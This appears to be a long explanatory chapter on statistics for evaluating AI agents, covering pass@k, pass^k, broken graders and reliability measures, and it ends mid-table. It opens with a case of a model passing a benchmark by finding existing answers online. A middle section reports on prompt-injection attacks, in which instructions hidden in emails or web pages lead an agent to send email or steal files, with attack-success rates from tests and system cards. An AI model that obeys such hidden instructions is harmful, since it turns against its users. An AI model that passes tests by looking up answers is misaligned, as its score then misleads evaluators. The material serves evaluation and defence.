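The 63% overstates how much Opus 4.8 depended on finding the answer. The runs in which it found the answer account for about 55 points of its score, but the score fell only 14 points when Cursor cut off access, so the model could apparently solve most of those problems unaided. Some of the 14-point drop may come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation.

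When an agent finds an existing fix by searching, the fix does repair the code, so a final-state grader is right to pass it. But the score isn't evidence that the agent could fix a bug nobody has fixed before. Pass@k makes this problem worse because the agent needs only one lucky search in k runs to pass.

### How CORE-Bench went from 42% to 95%

CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 scored 42% at first and 95% after fixes to the grading and a switch to a less restrictive agent framework. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post from the benchmark's developers, reports that switching the framework to Claude Code raised the score from 42% to 78% and correcting the grading then raised it to 95%, so the grading corrections accounted for about a third of the gain.

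One of the grading faults came from using repeated runs to set the range of accepted answers. The developers had run each paper's code three times by hand and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval around their results. When all three runs gave the same number, the interval had no width, so an answer of 96.12 could fail because the expected value was 96.124991….

The developers marked eight scenarios as correct after reading the agent's answers and removed one whose data was no longer online. They hadn't noticed these problems earlier because the best agents scored only about 20% when the benchmark was built. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard gives a hand-corrected score, 95%, only for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, so comparing it with the other agents' uncorrected scores would be unfair.

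### When every run fails

Anthropic advises that a scenario is probably broken if a frontier model fails it on all of 100 runs. To see why, suppose 5 out of 100 scenarios are impossible to pass, and the agent's success probabilities on the other 95 are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Averaged over those probabilities, the chance that the agent fails a sound scenario on all n runs is 1/(n + 1).

After one run each, about 52 scenarios have failed, and only 5 of them are broken. After 20 runs, between 9 and 10 have failed every time, and about half of those are broken. After 100 runs, about 6 have failed every time, and 5 of those are broken. Repeated runs are therefore a very good way to find broken scenarios, though they can't fix them.

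A weak agent has a success probability close to zero on many sound scenarios, so its failure on every run is weaker evidence that a scenario is faulty. Other agents' results can help show whether the scenario is passable. The GPT-6 Astra agent failed 147 of Li and colleagues' scenarios on all 20 runs, but the Kimi-K3 agent failed only 31 on all 20. The Kimi-K3 agent therefore passed at least 116 of the 147 at least once, so those scenarios are passable unless the grader passed it wrongly. Running a reference solution through the grader is a more direct test, since the grader for a sound scenario must at least accept that solution.

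The evaluator has to read transcripts to learn why a scenario fails, because the counts don't include the reason. In one run that Dong and colleagues examined, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen stayed the same. In another, the agent gave a correct list of book recommendations and the grader rejected it. Each run counts as one failure. Anthropic describes a subtler case, in which the instructions in scenarios from the evaluation group METR were to reach a certain score, but the grader required agents to exceed it. Agents that ignored the instruction therefore did better than those that followed it and failed.

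Reviewers can miss false failures when transcripts are incomplete. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, one of their model reviewers found 8 false failures instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. Transcripts can also include actions the agent never took. Chen cites a bug report that found that 65.3% of 2,334 records in a public archive of τ-bench airline runs end with actions the grader had added from the reference solution. In 58 records, the full reference solution appears although the agent never used a tool.

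Reviewers also disagree with each other. Dong and colleagues had four reviewers, and on the 104 runs that all four judged, their estimates of the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. Reviewing only failures can raise a score but never lower it, so an evaluator should also review passes.

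## When is one success in k attempts enough?

Pass@k describes what a user gets only when four conditions hold: the user can recognise a success, failed attempts do no harm, each attempt starts afresh, and the extra attempts are worth the time and money. Writing code in a sandbox (an isolated copy of a system) can meet all four. Issuing a refund in a live shop usually can't, so pass@k overstates what retrying achieves there. The metric also suits two questions that have little to do with user experience: whether an agent can do a task at all, and whether an attacker with many tries will eventually get through.

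### Fixing a bug and refunding a kettle

Suppose a developer has an agent attempt a bug fix ten times, each in a fresh copy of the project, and runs the project's tests on every result. The developer keeps a version that passes and deletes the rest. The attempts can't affect each other, and they use only computing time and some waiting. If the tests are good, the developer gets a working fix whenever at least one attempt succeeds, and pass@10 measures how often that happens.

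Whether one success is enough depends mostly on the tests. Without them, the developer has to pick one of the ten programs at random, and that pick works only as often as pass@1. Mediocre tests don't help much on hard problems. If 5% of attempts are right and the tests also accept 5% of the wrong ones, nearly half of the accepted programs are wrong, however many attempts the developer makes. A benchmark's pass@k is calculated using its own grader, so a developer with weaker tests will get a lower success rate than the published score.

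The cost per success can also be higher than the cost per run suggests. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time needs 20 attempts per success on average. At $6.27 per run, the highest average model charge in Fu and colleagues' experiments, each success would cost about $125 on average.

When an agent issues a live refund, the shop can confirm success by checking the payment record, but the agent's closing message isn't enough. If the refund went through but the confirmation was lost, an agent that tries again may refund the customer twice. A failed attempt may refund the wrong item or send the money to the wrong card, and the next attempt starts with the records as the failed one left them. The extra computing costs little, but the customer may have to answer the same questions again.

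According to Anthropic's guide, evaluators are often most interested in the first try, even with coding agents. That makes sense, since a developer who asks for one fix and receives one doesn't benefit from nine other attempts.

### Brooker's dice

In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (2026), Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services who works on AI agents, objects that pass@k can make anything look good at some fairly low k. A six-sided die that "succeeds" when it lands on a six has a pass@3 of 42% (Brooker mistakenly gives 45%) and a pass@10 of 84%. A twenty-sided die with one winning face has a pass@25 of 72% and a pass@100 of 99.4%, although it fails on 95% of throws. Brooker points out that people are much less forgiving, and that someone who tries an agent ten times and sees it work once will conclude that it's junk.

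A die is an imperfect model of an agent because every throw has the same chance of success, whereas an agent's chance of success varies between scenarios. The GPT-6 Astra agent in Li and colleagues' study had a pass@20 of 71%, but a die with the same average success rate would have a pass@20 very close to 100%.

Brooker is still right that 71% is no guide to what a user gets from one attempt, so evaluators should publish pass@1 beside any pass@k. A large gap between the two can come from luck alone, as it does with the twenty-sided die. Bjarnason and colleagues take a large gap as a sign that an agent could solve many tasks but needs several attempts to find the right path. This is reasonable for software faults, because they are hard to fix by luck.

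Brooker allows an exception for simple tasks with reliable evaluators and no people in the loop. For these tasks, the cost grows linearly with the number of attempts, while the chance of failing every time shrinks exponentially. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time fails twice in a row only 4% of the time, and three times in a row 0.8%. The exception should probably be narrower for agents that act on live systems, because a reliable evaluator can detect a payment to the wrong card but can't reverse it.

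### Retrying without a reset

Suppose each attempt at a refund succeeds with probability 0.5, fails harmlessly with probability 0.4 and does irreversible damage with probability 0.1. The agent tries again only after a harmless failure. It reaches a second attempt 40% of the time and a third 16% of the time, so its chance of completing the job within three attempts is

0.5 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.16) = 78%

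and its chance of doing damage is 0.1 × 1.56 = 15.6%. In the remaining 6.4% of cases, it fails harmlessly three times.

| | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent completes the job | 50% | 70% | 78% | 83.3% |
| Agent does damage | 10% | 14% | 15.6% | 16.7% |
| Pass@k from isolated runs | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 100% |

Pass@3 is 9.5 points higher than the real success rate because it includes cases where one run does damage and a later run succeeds in a clean copy of the shop. A real customer has only one account, so a later run would start with that damage in place.

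*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn without resets, gives the general formula. If the chance of entering an irreversible state at step t is ε_t, the chance of never having entered one is the product of the terms (1 − ε_t), which can only fall as steps accumulate. The refund agent's risk levels off at 16.7% because it stops when it succeeds. If it couldn't recognise a success and always made three attempts, it would do damage 27.1% of the time.

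The table uses the same probabilities for a retry as for the first attempt. In practice, a harmless failure is often a sign that the request is harder than average. Suppose half the requests are easy, with a 0.9 chance of success and a 0.1 chance of harmless failure. The other half are hard, with a 0.1 chance of success, 0.7 of harmless failure and 0.2 of damage. The average chances on a first attempt are the same as before, but seven out of eight harmless failures now come from hard requests. A second attempt after a harmless failure therefore succeeds 20% of the time and does damage 17.5% of the time.

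Within three attempts, this agent completes 60.9% of jobs and does damage in 21.9%. Compared with a single attempt, retrying raises the success rate by 10.9 percentage points and the damage rate by 11.9. Pass@3 from isolated runs would be 63.5%, which is close to the true success rate but doesn't account for the damage.

A real retry also starts from whatever the last attempt left behind. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can revise work in progress, separates an agent's context (the text that the model works from) from the changes it has made to the world. Software can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but it can undo only some of the changes. It can't undo a settled financial transaction, for example. An agent restarted after a bad refund may therefore have no record in its context of a mistake that is still in the database. In ChainSWE, described earlier,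 agents fixed far fewer bugs when they had to continue from their own earlier code, which suggests that inherited mistakes can matter a lot.

What a failed attempt leaves behind can also help the next one. If the first attempt returns an error message naming the missing field, and that message is still in the agent's context, the second attempt may be more likely to succeed than a fresh run. Bjarnason and colleagues call pass@k an optimistic bound. It is usually optimistic for agents that act on live systems, but it isn't strictly a bound, because it assumes independent runs, and retries that learn from earlier failures can succeed more often.

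To learn what retries will achieve, an evaluator can count up to three attempts without a reset as one run and grade the final state. The grader should also distinguish harmless failures from damage, which a pass-or-fail score doesn't do. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, finds a related gap in benchmarks such as τ-bench and AppWorld, which don't score whether anyone could trace an irreversible action, such as a payment, and repair it if it later proved to be unauthorised.

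### Finding out what an agent can do at all

One success can be enough to show that an agent is able to solve a problem, provided the success wasn't a lucky guess. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used pass@k this way in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* to study reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for succeeding. Such training might teach a model to solve new problems or only make it more consistent on those it could already solve sometimes. Pass@1 can rise in either case, but pass@k at a large k should rise mainly if the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before.

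Earlier research on maths problems found that the pass@k curves of trained and untrained models converged as k grew, which suggested that training added consistency but no new abilities. Zhai and colleagues suspected that agents might differ, because an agent can use the result of one search to choose the next. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, it may have to look up the film and then the director. Their metric, PASS@(k,T), is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may use up to T rounds of interaction.

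The researchers compared three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model: the original, one trained to imitate 200 worked examples, and one trained by reinforcement learning on the same 200 problems. The test had 100 maths problems to solve without tools, 100 questions that compared two things, and 100 "bridge" questions like the one about the director. Each version made 64 attempts per problem. For the comparison and bridge questions, the researchers repeated this with limits of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5 searches.

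On bridge questions with up to five searches, the results were:

| Version | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.3% | 53.5% | 67.5% | 77% |
| Imitation | 27.4% | 48.9% | 64.1% | 73% |
| Reinforcement learning | 33.5% | 54.1% | 69.0% | 81% |

The original agent was slightly better on a single attempt, but the version trained with reinforcement learning overtook it at about four attempts and finished four points ahead. The trained version solved five questions that the original never did and missed one that the original solved. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do.

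The evidence for that is rather weak. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen by chance about 22% of the time. On the maths problems, which the training didn't cover, the reinforcement-learning version gained three problems and lost three, so just as many results changed where no effect was expected. A copy of the model saved slightly earlier in training solved 78 bridge questions, only one more than the original. The advantage over imitation is more convincing. Only the reinforcement-learning version solved nine of the questions, and only the imitation version solved one, a split that would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

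It's also hard to establish that a model can't solve something. A model with a 1% chance of solving a question on each attempt has a 53% chance of failing all 64 of its attempts. Zhai and colleagues define a problem as within an agent's ability if the agent would succeed at least once given unlimited attempts. By that standard almost any question with a short answer qualifies, because even a model that picks words at random has a tiny chance of writing the answer. They also attribute the improvement to the model making better use of strategies it already had. Whether that counts as a new ability or greater consistency depends partly on how many attempts the researcher allows.

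Guessing makes a large k even less informative. Without any searches, the imitation version answered 67% of the 100 comparison questions correctly at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 26.7% on a single attempt. Many of these successes were probably guesses, since a comparison question often names both possible answers.

The number of searches mattered less than the film example suggests. The original solved 67 bridge questions with one search, 76 with two and 77 with five, perhaps because the search tool covered only ten paragraphs per question. On comparison questions, raising the limit from two searches to five lowered the original's pass@1 from 31.6% to 18.6%, but its pass@64 stayed at 82%. Zhai and colleagues prove that the score can't fall when the limit rises, but the proof assumes the agent behaves the same under both limits.

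The experiments used one small model at one temperature, with a read-only search tool. Failed attempts didn't change the environment, so the conditions for pass@k held. The results may not carry over to agents that do change their environment.

Milletarì and Kundu warn against using a large gap between pass@1 and pass@k to forecast what training will achieve, because pass@k describes repeated attempts by the current model and neither predicts nor limits its performance after training. On the bridge questions, for example, the original model had a gap of about 41 points between pass@1 and pass@64, yet its pass@1 was slightly lower after reinforcement learning.

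### When one success does the harm

A developer who wants to know how likely an agent is to cause harm also needs to count single successes by an attacker. In *agent hijacking*, also called *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page, and an agent that reads them carries them out. The attacker may lose almost nothing when an attempt fails, and can send the same email to a thousand people, each with an agent that starts afresh.

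In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested whether repeated attempts made hijacking attacks on AI agents more successful. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes attacks that tried to make an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, carry out five tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each attack and 80% with 25 attempts.

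If every attack had been 57% likely to succeed on each attempt, 25 attempts would have brought the average to almost 100%, so some attacks must have been much harder than others. CAISI recommends publishing the rate for each task, because averaging gives equal weight to a harmless email and a theft of files. The choice of attack mattered even more than repetition in these experiments. In one test environment, new attacks developed for this model succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing attack.

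Not all developers publish results for repeated attempts. In May 2026, VentureBeat compared safety documents from four companies. Anthropic's showed how attack success grew with the number of attempts, OpenAI's gave a single score, and Google's and Meta's had no results for repeated attempts.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card (a developer's account of a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports attackers' chances of success on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The chance of at least one success was 0.1% in one attempt, 0.7% in ten and 1.0% in 15. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. When success is this rare, the chance grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5.5 describes that model's results as similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it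 covers.

The number of attempts can matter less than which agent the attacker faces. In Anthropic's July system card, attackers succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 2.0% of the time with 15 attempts against Opus 5. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Gray Swan tested the other companies' models with whatever safeguards their public versions had. The July figure for Opus 5 also can't be compared with the 4.8% in September, because by then the benchmark had grown from 28 scenarios to 37 and the tests of Opus 5 included safety filters that could pass a request to an older model.

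Another test used an automated attacker that had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios it then attacked, with 200 attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, but 31 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success. A stronger version of the attacker produced these results against models with their reasoning mode on and without an extra layer of protection:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
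|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 |

A large enough k can make almost any agent look unsafe, which is Brooker's objection in reverse. The share of successful attempts differs more than fourfold between Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, but after 200 attempts, the number of scenarios with at least one success is nearly the same for both. The table also describes complete products more than models. A safety filter sent about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks came through those requests.

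The right k for a risk estimate depends on how many attempts a real attacker would get. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they are targeting, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Detection makes retrying less useful, as irreversible damage does when an agent retries a refund. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 4% chance of getting the attacker caught and blocked, an attacker allowed up to 100 attempts has about a 20% chance of success, whereas pass@100, which ignores detection, is 63%.

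## How reliably do agents repeat a success?

Agents that can do a job once often fail to do it every time, and pass@1 doesn't show how often. In a test of 507 business scenarios with 20 runs each, the agent with the highest average succeeded in 66.5% of runs but passed only 47.5% of the scenarios in all 20. Another agent had almost the same average but passed only about half as many scenarios in all 20 runs. Pass^k shows this difference, but it doesn't cover varied users or the harm a failure does. Two groups of researchers proposed broader measures in 2026.

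### Twenty runs of 507 scenarios

Few evaluators do enough runs to measure pass^k at a large k. Li and colleagues ran every scenario in their benchmark, Thinkingbox-bench, 20 times with each of 18 models. Version 5 of their paper, dated November 3, 2026, has the latest results, though figures from earlier versions still circulate.

The scenarios are set at five invented companies: an online shop (98 scenarios), a hotel-booking firm (104), a car insurer (100), the internal IT desk of an online bank (104), and the IT and HR desk of a consulting firm (101). Li and colleagues based them on confidential records of real support work and replaced every person, order and account with a made-up one. They don't claim that the mix represents business work in general. They left out any workflow with several defensible outcomes, because the grader compares the database with a single target.

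Every run starts from the same restored database and the same opening message. A small model, GPT-5.4-mini, then plays the customer, and its wording varies from run to run.

### The power shortcut on real data

If an agent had the same chance of success on every scenario, its pass^20 would be its pass@1 raised to the 20th power. The table compares that value with the share of scenarios each agent passed on all 20 runs. With exactly 20 runs per scenario, this share is the unbiased estimate of pass^20.

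| Agent's model | pass@1 | pass@1 to the 20th power | Passed all 20 runs | Passed at least one run (pass@20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 0.03% | 47.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 0.02% | 25.2% | 91.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 0.002% | 45.6% | 71.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 0.001% | 13.4% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 0.0002% | 7.5% | 89.4% |

For Opus 5, the shortcut's estimate is too low by a factor of more than 1,000. The shortcut is also wrong for pass@20, where it gives almost exactly 100% for all five agents.

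The shortcut described in the section on calculation ignores differences between scenarios. The Opus 5 agent passed 241 scenarios on every run, failed 106 on every run and had mixed results on the other 160. An agent that was equally good at every scenario would need a 96.3% success rate to reach the same pass^20.

Li and colleagues' published pass^20 figures differ slightly from the table: 47.53% for Opus 5, 17.60% for Kimi-K3 and 10.93% for Qwen3.8-27B. They say they applied the power formula to each scenario's observed success rate, which biases the result upwards. They chose it because the counting method gives zero to any scenario with fewer than k successes and so barely separates weak agents. But the Opus 5 figure is exactly 241/507, so it almost certainly comes from counting. The published figures therefore understate Opus 5's lead a little. Counting all-pass scenarios for every agent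 avoids this inconsistency.

Over a whole benchmark, the shortcut of raising pass@1 to the power k fails even when every run is independent, because some scenarios are harder than others. Its failure is therefore not evidence that runs influence one another. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a test of agents under production-like stress, defines pass^k for a single task. It correctly notes that, for one task, pass^k equals pass@1 to the power k if runs are independent, and that coupling between runs often causes deviations.

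### What a buyer can learn from two similar averages

The agents built on Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 differ by 1.1 percentage points on pass@1, well within the margin of error. A company that gives each request to an agent once, and whose requests resemble the benchmark, should expect about the same number of successes from either. The agents differ in how much the company can do about their failures.

Scenarios that the agent never passed account for 62% of failed runs for Opus 5 and 26% for GPT-5.4. Suppose a company tests each agent, then has people handle the kinds of request that the agent always failed. With Opus 5, people would handle 21% of requests, and the agent would succeed on 84% of the rest. With GPT-5.4, people would handle 9%, and the agent would succeed on 72% of the rest. This assumes that the company can tell which incoming requests match the ones it tested, which is harder in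 practice than on a benchmark.

GPT-5.4 is more attractive where a company can safely retry, because it passed more of the scenarios at least once.

Pass@1 varies so much by type of work that a buyer should consider that first. On hotel bookings, GPT-5.4 scored 68.1% and Opus 5 scored 50.0%. At the consulting firm, Opus 5 scored higher, with 66.2% to GPT-5.4's 54.6%. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, scored 68.6% in the online shop and 8.3% at the car insurer.

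Errors by the simulated customer may explain part of the gap in consistency between the Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 agents. Li and colleagues had two language models check the customer's replies for invented or contradictory facts in 1,000 conversations per agent. The models flagged about 9 replies for Opus 5 and 53 for GPT-5.4, but human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of flags drawn from all the agents' conversations. Even if false replies spoiled just 2.5% of conversations, an otherwise perfect agent would pass all 20 runs of a scenario only 60% of the time. But false replies can't explain most of GPT-5.4's inconsistency, because it succeeded in only 61% of runs on the 334 scenarios where its results were mixed.

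### How the failed runs went wrong

Li and colleagues sorted failed runs into four types, and the figures below are averages over 14 models:

- **Tool problems (79.9%).** A tool returned an error, an action wasn't allowed yet or a search found nothing, and the agent didn't recover.
- **Wrong change (10.3%).** The agent changed the database, but the result didn't meet the requirements.
- **Unfinished conversation (7.0%).** The agent tried to act but ended with an incomplete or contradictory reply, or without a confirmation it needed.
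- **No change (2.9%).** The agent gathered the information and never took the required action.

In one run at the bank, an employee with read-only access to an administration tool asked for permission to make changes. The bank's policy was to treat this as a new access request. The agent instead tried to grant the higher level directly. The system returned an error stating that the employee already had access to that application, and the agent didn't recover.

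Tool problems make up 96.4% of failures for Opus 5 and 97.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Li and colleagues sort failures by applying their rules in a fixed order, with tool problems first. A run with a failed search and a refund to the wrong customer therefore counts as a tool problem, even if the search had nothing to do with the refund. They describe the types as observable signs, not causes, so the percentages don't show that better error handling would fix nearly all failures.

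### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that repeating a success is only one part of being reliable. They propose twelve measures in four groups, drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Group | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and use similar amounts of computing |
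| Robustness | How much accuracy falls when tools fail, when data formats and tool interfaces change, or when someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher on tasks the agent gets right, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

One measure of consistency compares how much an agent's outcomes vary between runs with the maximum variation possible at its accuracy. This separates consistency from ability, whereas pass^k combines the two. In Li and colleagues' results, for example, the agent built on MiniMax-M2.5 failed all 20 runs in 504 of 507 scenarios, so its outcomes hardly varied even though its pass^20 was zero.

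Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of web browsing and file handling, and 26 airline scenarios from τ-bench, leaving out the remaining 24, in which other researchers had found errors. Each agent ran each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. Further runs used reworded requests, altered data formats, or tools that failed 20% of the time.

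Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA. Outcomes remained inconsistent for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order.

Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats. Rewording the request caused more trouble, which is surprising because it seems a smaller disturbance than a broken tool. However, the tool-failure tests were fairly gentle because the software retried a failed call up to three times, with a better chance of recovery each time. Many faults may therefore have cleared before they could affect the result.

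Agents built on newer models, especially Claude models, stated confidence closer to their real success rates. On GAIA, however, their ability to tell successes from failures hardly improved, and it got worse in some recent models. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a person decide which results to check.

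The study uses twelve measures, but its evidence is limited. The airline results come from only 26 scenarios, each benchmark used only one agent framework, and a language model judged safety. The study does show that an agent can become more accurate without becoming much more consistent. It doesn't test whether failures are independent, because measuring how much outcomes vary can't show whether one run affected another.

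### Longer tasks and correlated mistakes

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) study how agents perform as tasks get longer. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, in four length groups, from under five minutes to over two hours of human work. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each of two agent frameworks, for 23,392 completed runs. The models included DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.5, which newer versions have since replaced.

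They propose four measures:

- The *reliability decay curve* is pass^k plotted against task length.
- The *graceful degradation score* gives partial credit for the parts of a task that the agent completes.
- The *variance amplification factor* compares how much results vary on long and short tasks.
- The *meltdown onset point* is the step at which an agent's choice of tools suddenly becomes disorderly.

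Although they define the curve with pass^k, their main tables give pass@1 and partial credit. In the simpler framework, average pass@1 fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest. The size of the decline depended heavily on the type of work. Partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing, where a job that takes a person an hour may need only a few tool calls.

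Models with similar scores on short tasks sometimes had very different scores on long ones. Llama 3.3 70B scored 74.7% on the shortest tasks and 54.5% on the longest, while Qwen3 30B scored 75.8% and 34.3%.

Khanal and colleagues also conclude that mistakes within a run are not independent. If every step had the same independent chance of failure, and a long task had four times as many steps as a short one, the success rate on long tasks would be the short-task rate to the fourth power. For Qwen3 30B, that would be 33.0%, but the actual rate was 22.2%. Khanal and colleagues attribute the shortfall to an agent's tendency to keep making mistakes once it starts.

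The paper's own results don't support that conclusion well. Eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than the same calculation predicts. DeepSeek V3 scored 84.8% against a prediction of 74.5%.

Correlated errors would also raise the success rate above what independence predicts. Suppose a task has two steps, each with a 10% chance of failure. If the failures are independent, both steps succeed 81% of the time. If the failures always occur together, both steps succeed 90% of the time, because all the failures fall in the same 10% of runs. A steeper fall than predicted more likely means that long tasks contain harder steps. Agents probably do make correlated mistakes, but this test can't show it. The test also covers only the steps within one run, so it can't show whether separate runs are independent.

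The variance measure has a similar weakness. Khanal and colleagues found that the strongest models had the highest values, between 2.37 and 2.60, and call this a sign of capability. But the variance of a pass-or-fail result is q(1 − q), where q is the pass rate, so it depends only on that rate. Qwen3 32B passed 72.7% of runs on the two shorter task lengths and 48.8% on the two longer ones. Those rates alone give a variance ratio of 1.26, the same as the published value. The same calculation comes fairly close for the other models. The measure therefore adds little to the pass rates and doesn't show how much results vary when an agent repeats the same task.

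The meltdown measure may not detect meltdowns. It flags agents that use many different tools within five steps, so it would miss an agent stuck in a loop with one tool. DeepSeek V3 had the highest meltdown rate on the longest tasks (19%) but was also among the best at them. Khanal and colleagues suggest this is because strong models attempt more ambitious strategies, but they haven't yet checked the measure against hand-labelled runs.

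### Limits of pass^k

Repeating one request 20 times doesn't show how an agent would handle 20 different users. Li and colleagues' simulated customers always open with the same message, cooperate throughout, and never change their minds or misremember an order number. An agent could pass every run and still fail when a real customer types "refund 4 the kettle thing pls". Evaluators can test for this by rewording the request for each run, as Rabanser and colleagues did with typos and abbreviations. If they also record the wording used in each run, they can tell whether failures come from the wording or from ordinary randomness.

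The choice of k is arbitrary, and it can reverse a ranking. Qwen3.8-27B beats Claude Opus 4.6 by 51.7% to 32.1% on pass@1, but it passed only 38 scenarios on all 20 runs, while Opus 4.6 passed 70. Reports can avoid relying on a single k by plotting pass^k for every k, as Li and colleagues do. They can also publish how many scenarios had no successes, one success, two successes and so on up to 20. Readers can use these counts to calculate pass@k and pass^k for any k up to 20, and to see whether failures are concentrated in a few scenarios or spread over many. The counts look more spread out than the true success probabilities because chance adds variation. An agent with a success probability of 0.5 will usually succeed on 6 to 14 of 20 runs.

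The way a company uses an agent may also determine which k to report. If the same request arrives every week and nobody checks the result, pass^52 is the chance of a year without a failure. For a customer who asks once, Milletarì and Kundu treat pass@1 as a central measure, because users want an agent to succeed the first time. Milletarì and Kundu also want evaluators to consider what each success costs.

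Pass^k and pass@1 count every failure equally, however much harm it does. Among the 79,853 failed runs that Li and colleagues analysed, 43.3% left an unwanted extra change in the database and 25.4% lacked a required change, with some runs in both groups. An extra change might be a duplicate support ticket or a refund to a stranger, and both metrics count either one the same as a request the agent never acted on. Partial credit doesn't solve this, since an agent can complete most of a job and do serious harm in the rest. It is better to report serious harm separately. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters.

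When pass^k is calculated from only k attempts per task, an agent that narrowly fails one attempt gets the same zero as an agent that badly fails them all. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical work, calculates pass^3 from exactly three attempts and also reports the gap between the best and worst reward on each task. On one group of 18 tasks, an agent scored zero on both pass@3 and pass^3, but the gap averaged 0.202, so its work varied between attempts.

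Like random grading errors, technical errors such as a model service not responding lower pass^k more as k grows. Li and colleagues count runs with such errors as failures. Evaluators can instead repeat those runs, provided they decide beforehand which errors qualify. Otherwise they may repeat only the failures they want to remove.

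## Is it better to add scenarios or to repeat them?

Repeating scenarios measures more precisely how well an agent does on those scenarios. For estimating how well it would do on others of the same kind, a run of a new scenario is at least as useful as another run of an old one, and usually much more useful. Repetition still makes sense when new scenarios take a lot of work to write, or when the evaluator needs a score such as pass^k, which requires several runs of each scenario.

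### Two targets

An evaluator may want to know an agent's success rate on exactly the scenarios tested or on all similar ones. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the first *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalized accuracy*.

The observed average estimates both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, but the margin of error is wider for the latter because a different sample of scenarios might have been easier or harder. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the publication, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

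A few benchmarks report two margins of error, one that treats the tasks as fixed and one that also allows for the choice of tasks. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a test of engineering design, ran an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 three times on each of 26 tasks. The first 95% interval for the agent's score was 0.305 to 0.326, and the second was wider.

### The variance of an average score

The *between-scenario variance*, σ_b², is the variance of the success probability p across scenarios. The *within-scenario variance*, σ_w², is the average over scenarios of p(1 − p), the variance of a single pass-or-fail result.

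Now suppose the evaluator picks a scenario at random and runs it n times. The scenario may be easier or harder than average, which contributes σ_b² to the variance of the result. The agent may also be lucky or unlucky on those n runs, which contributes σ_w²/n, because averaging n independent results divides their variance by n. Averaging over N independently chosen scenarios then divides the total by N:

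variance of the average score = σ_b²/N + σ_w²/(N × n)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Adding runs per scenario shrinks only the σ_w² term, while adding scenarios shrinks both terms. For benchmark accuracy, the scenarios are fixed, so the σ_b² term drops out and enough runs can make the error as small as the evaluator likes.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies this split to language models, with an example in which the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In that case, σ_b² is 1/12 and σ_w² is 1/6. The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for 100 such scenarios.

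| Runs per scenario | Total runs | Error for these 100 scenarios | Error for similar scenarios | Error for similar scenarios if every run used a new one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
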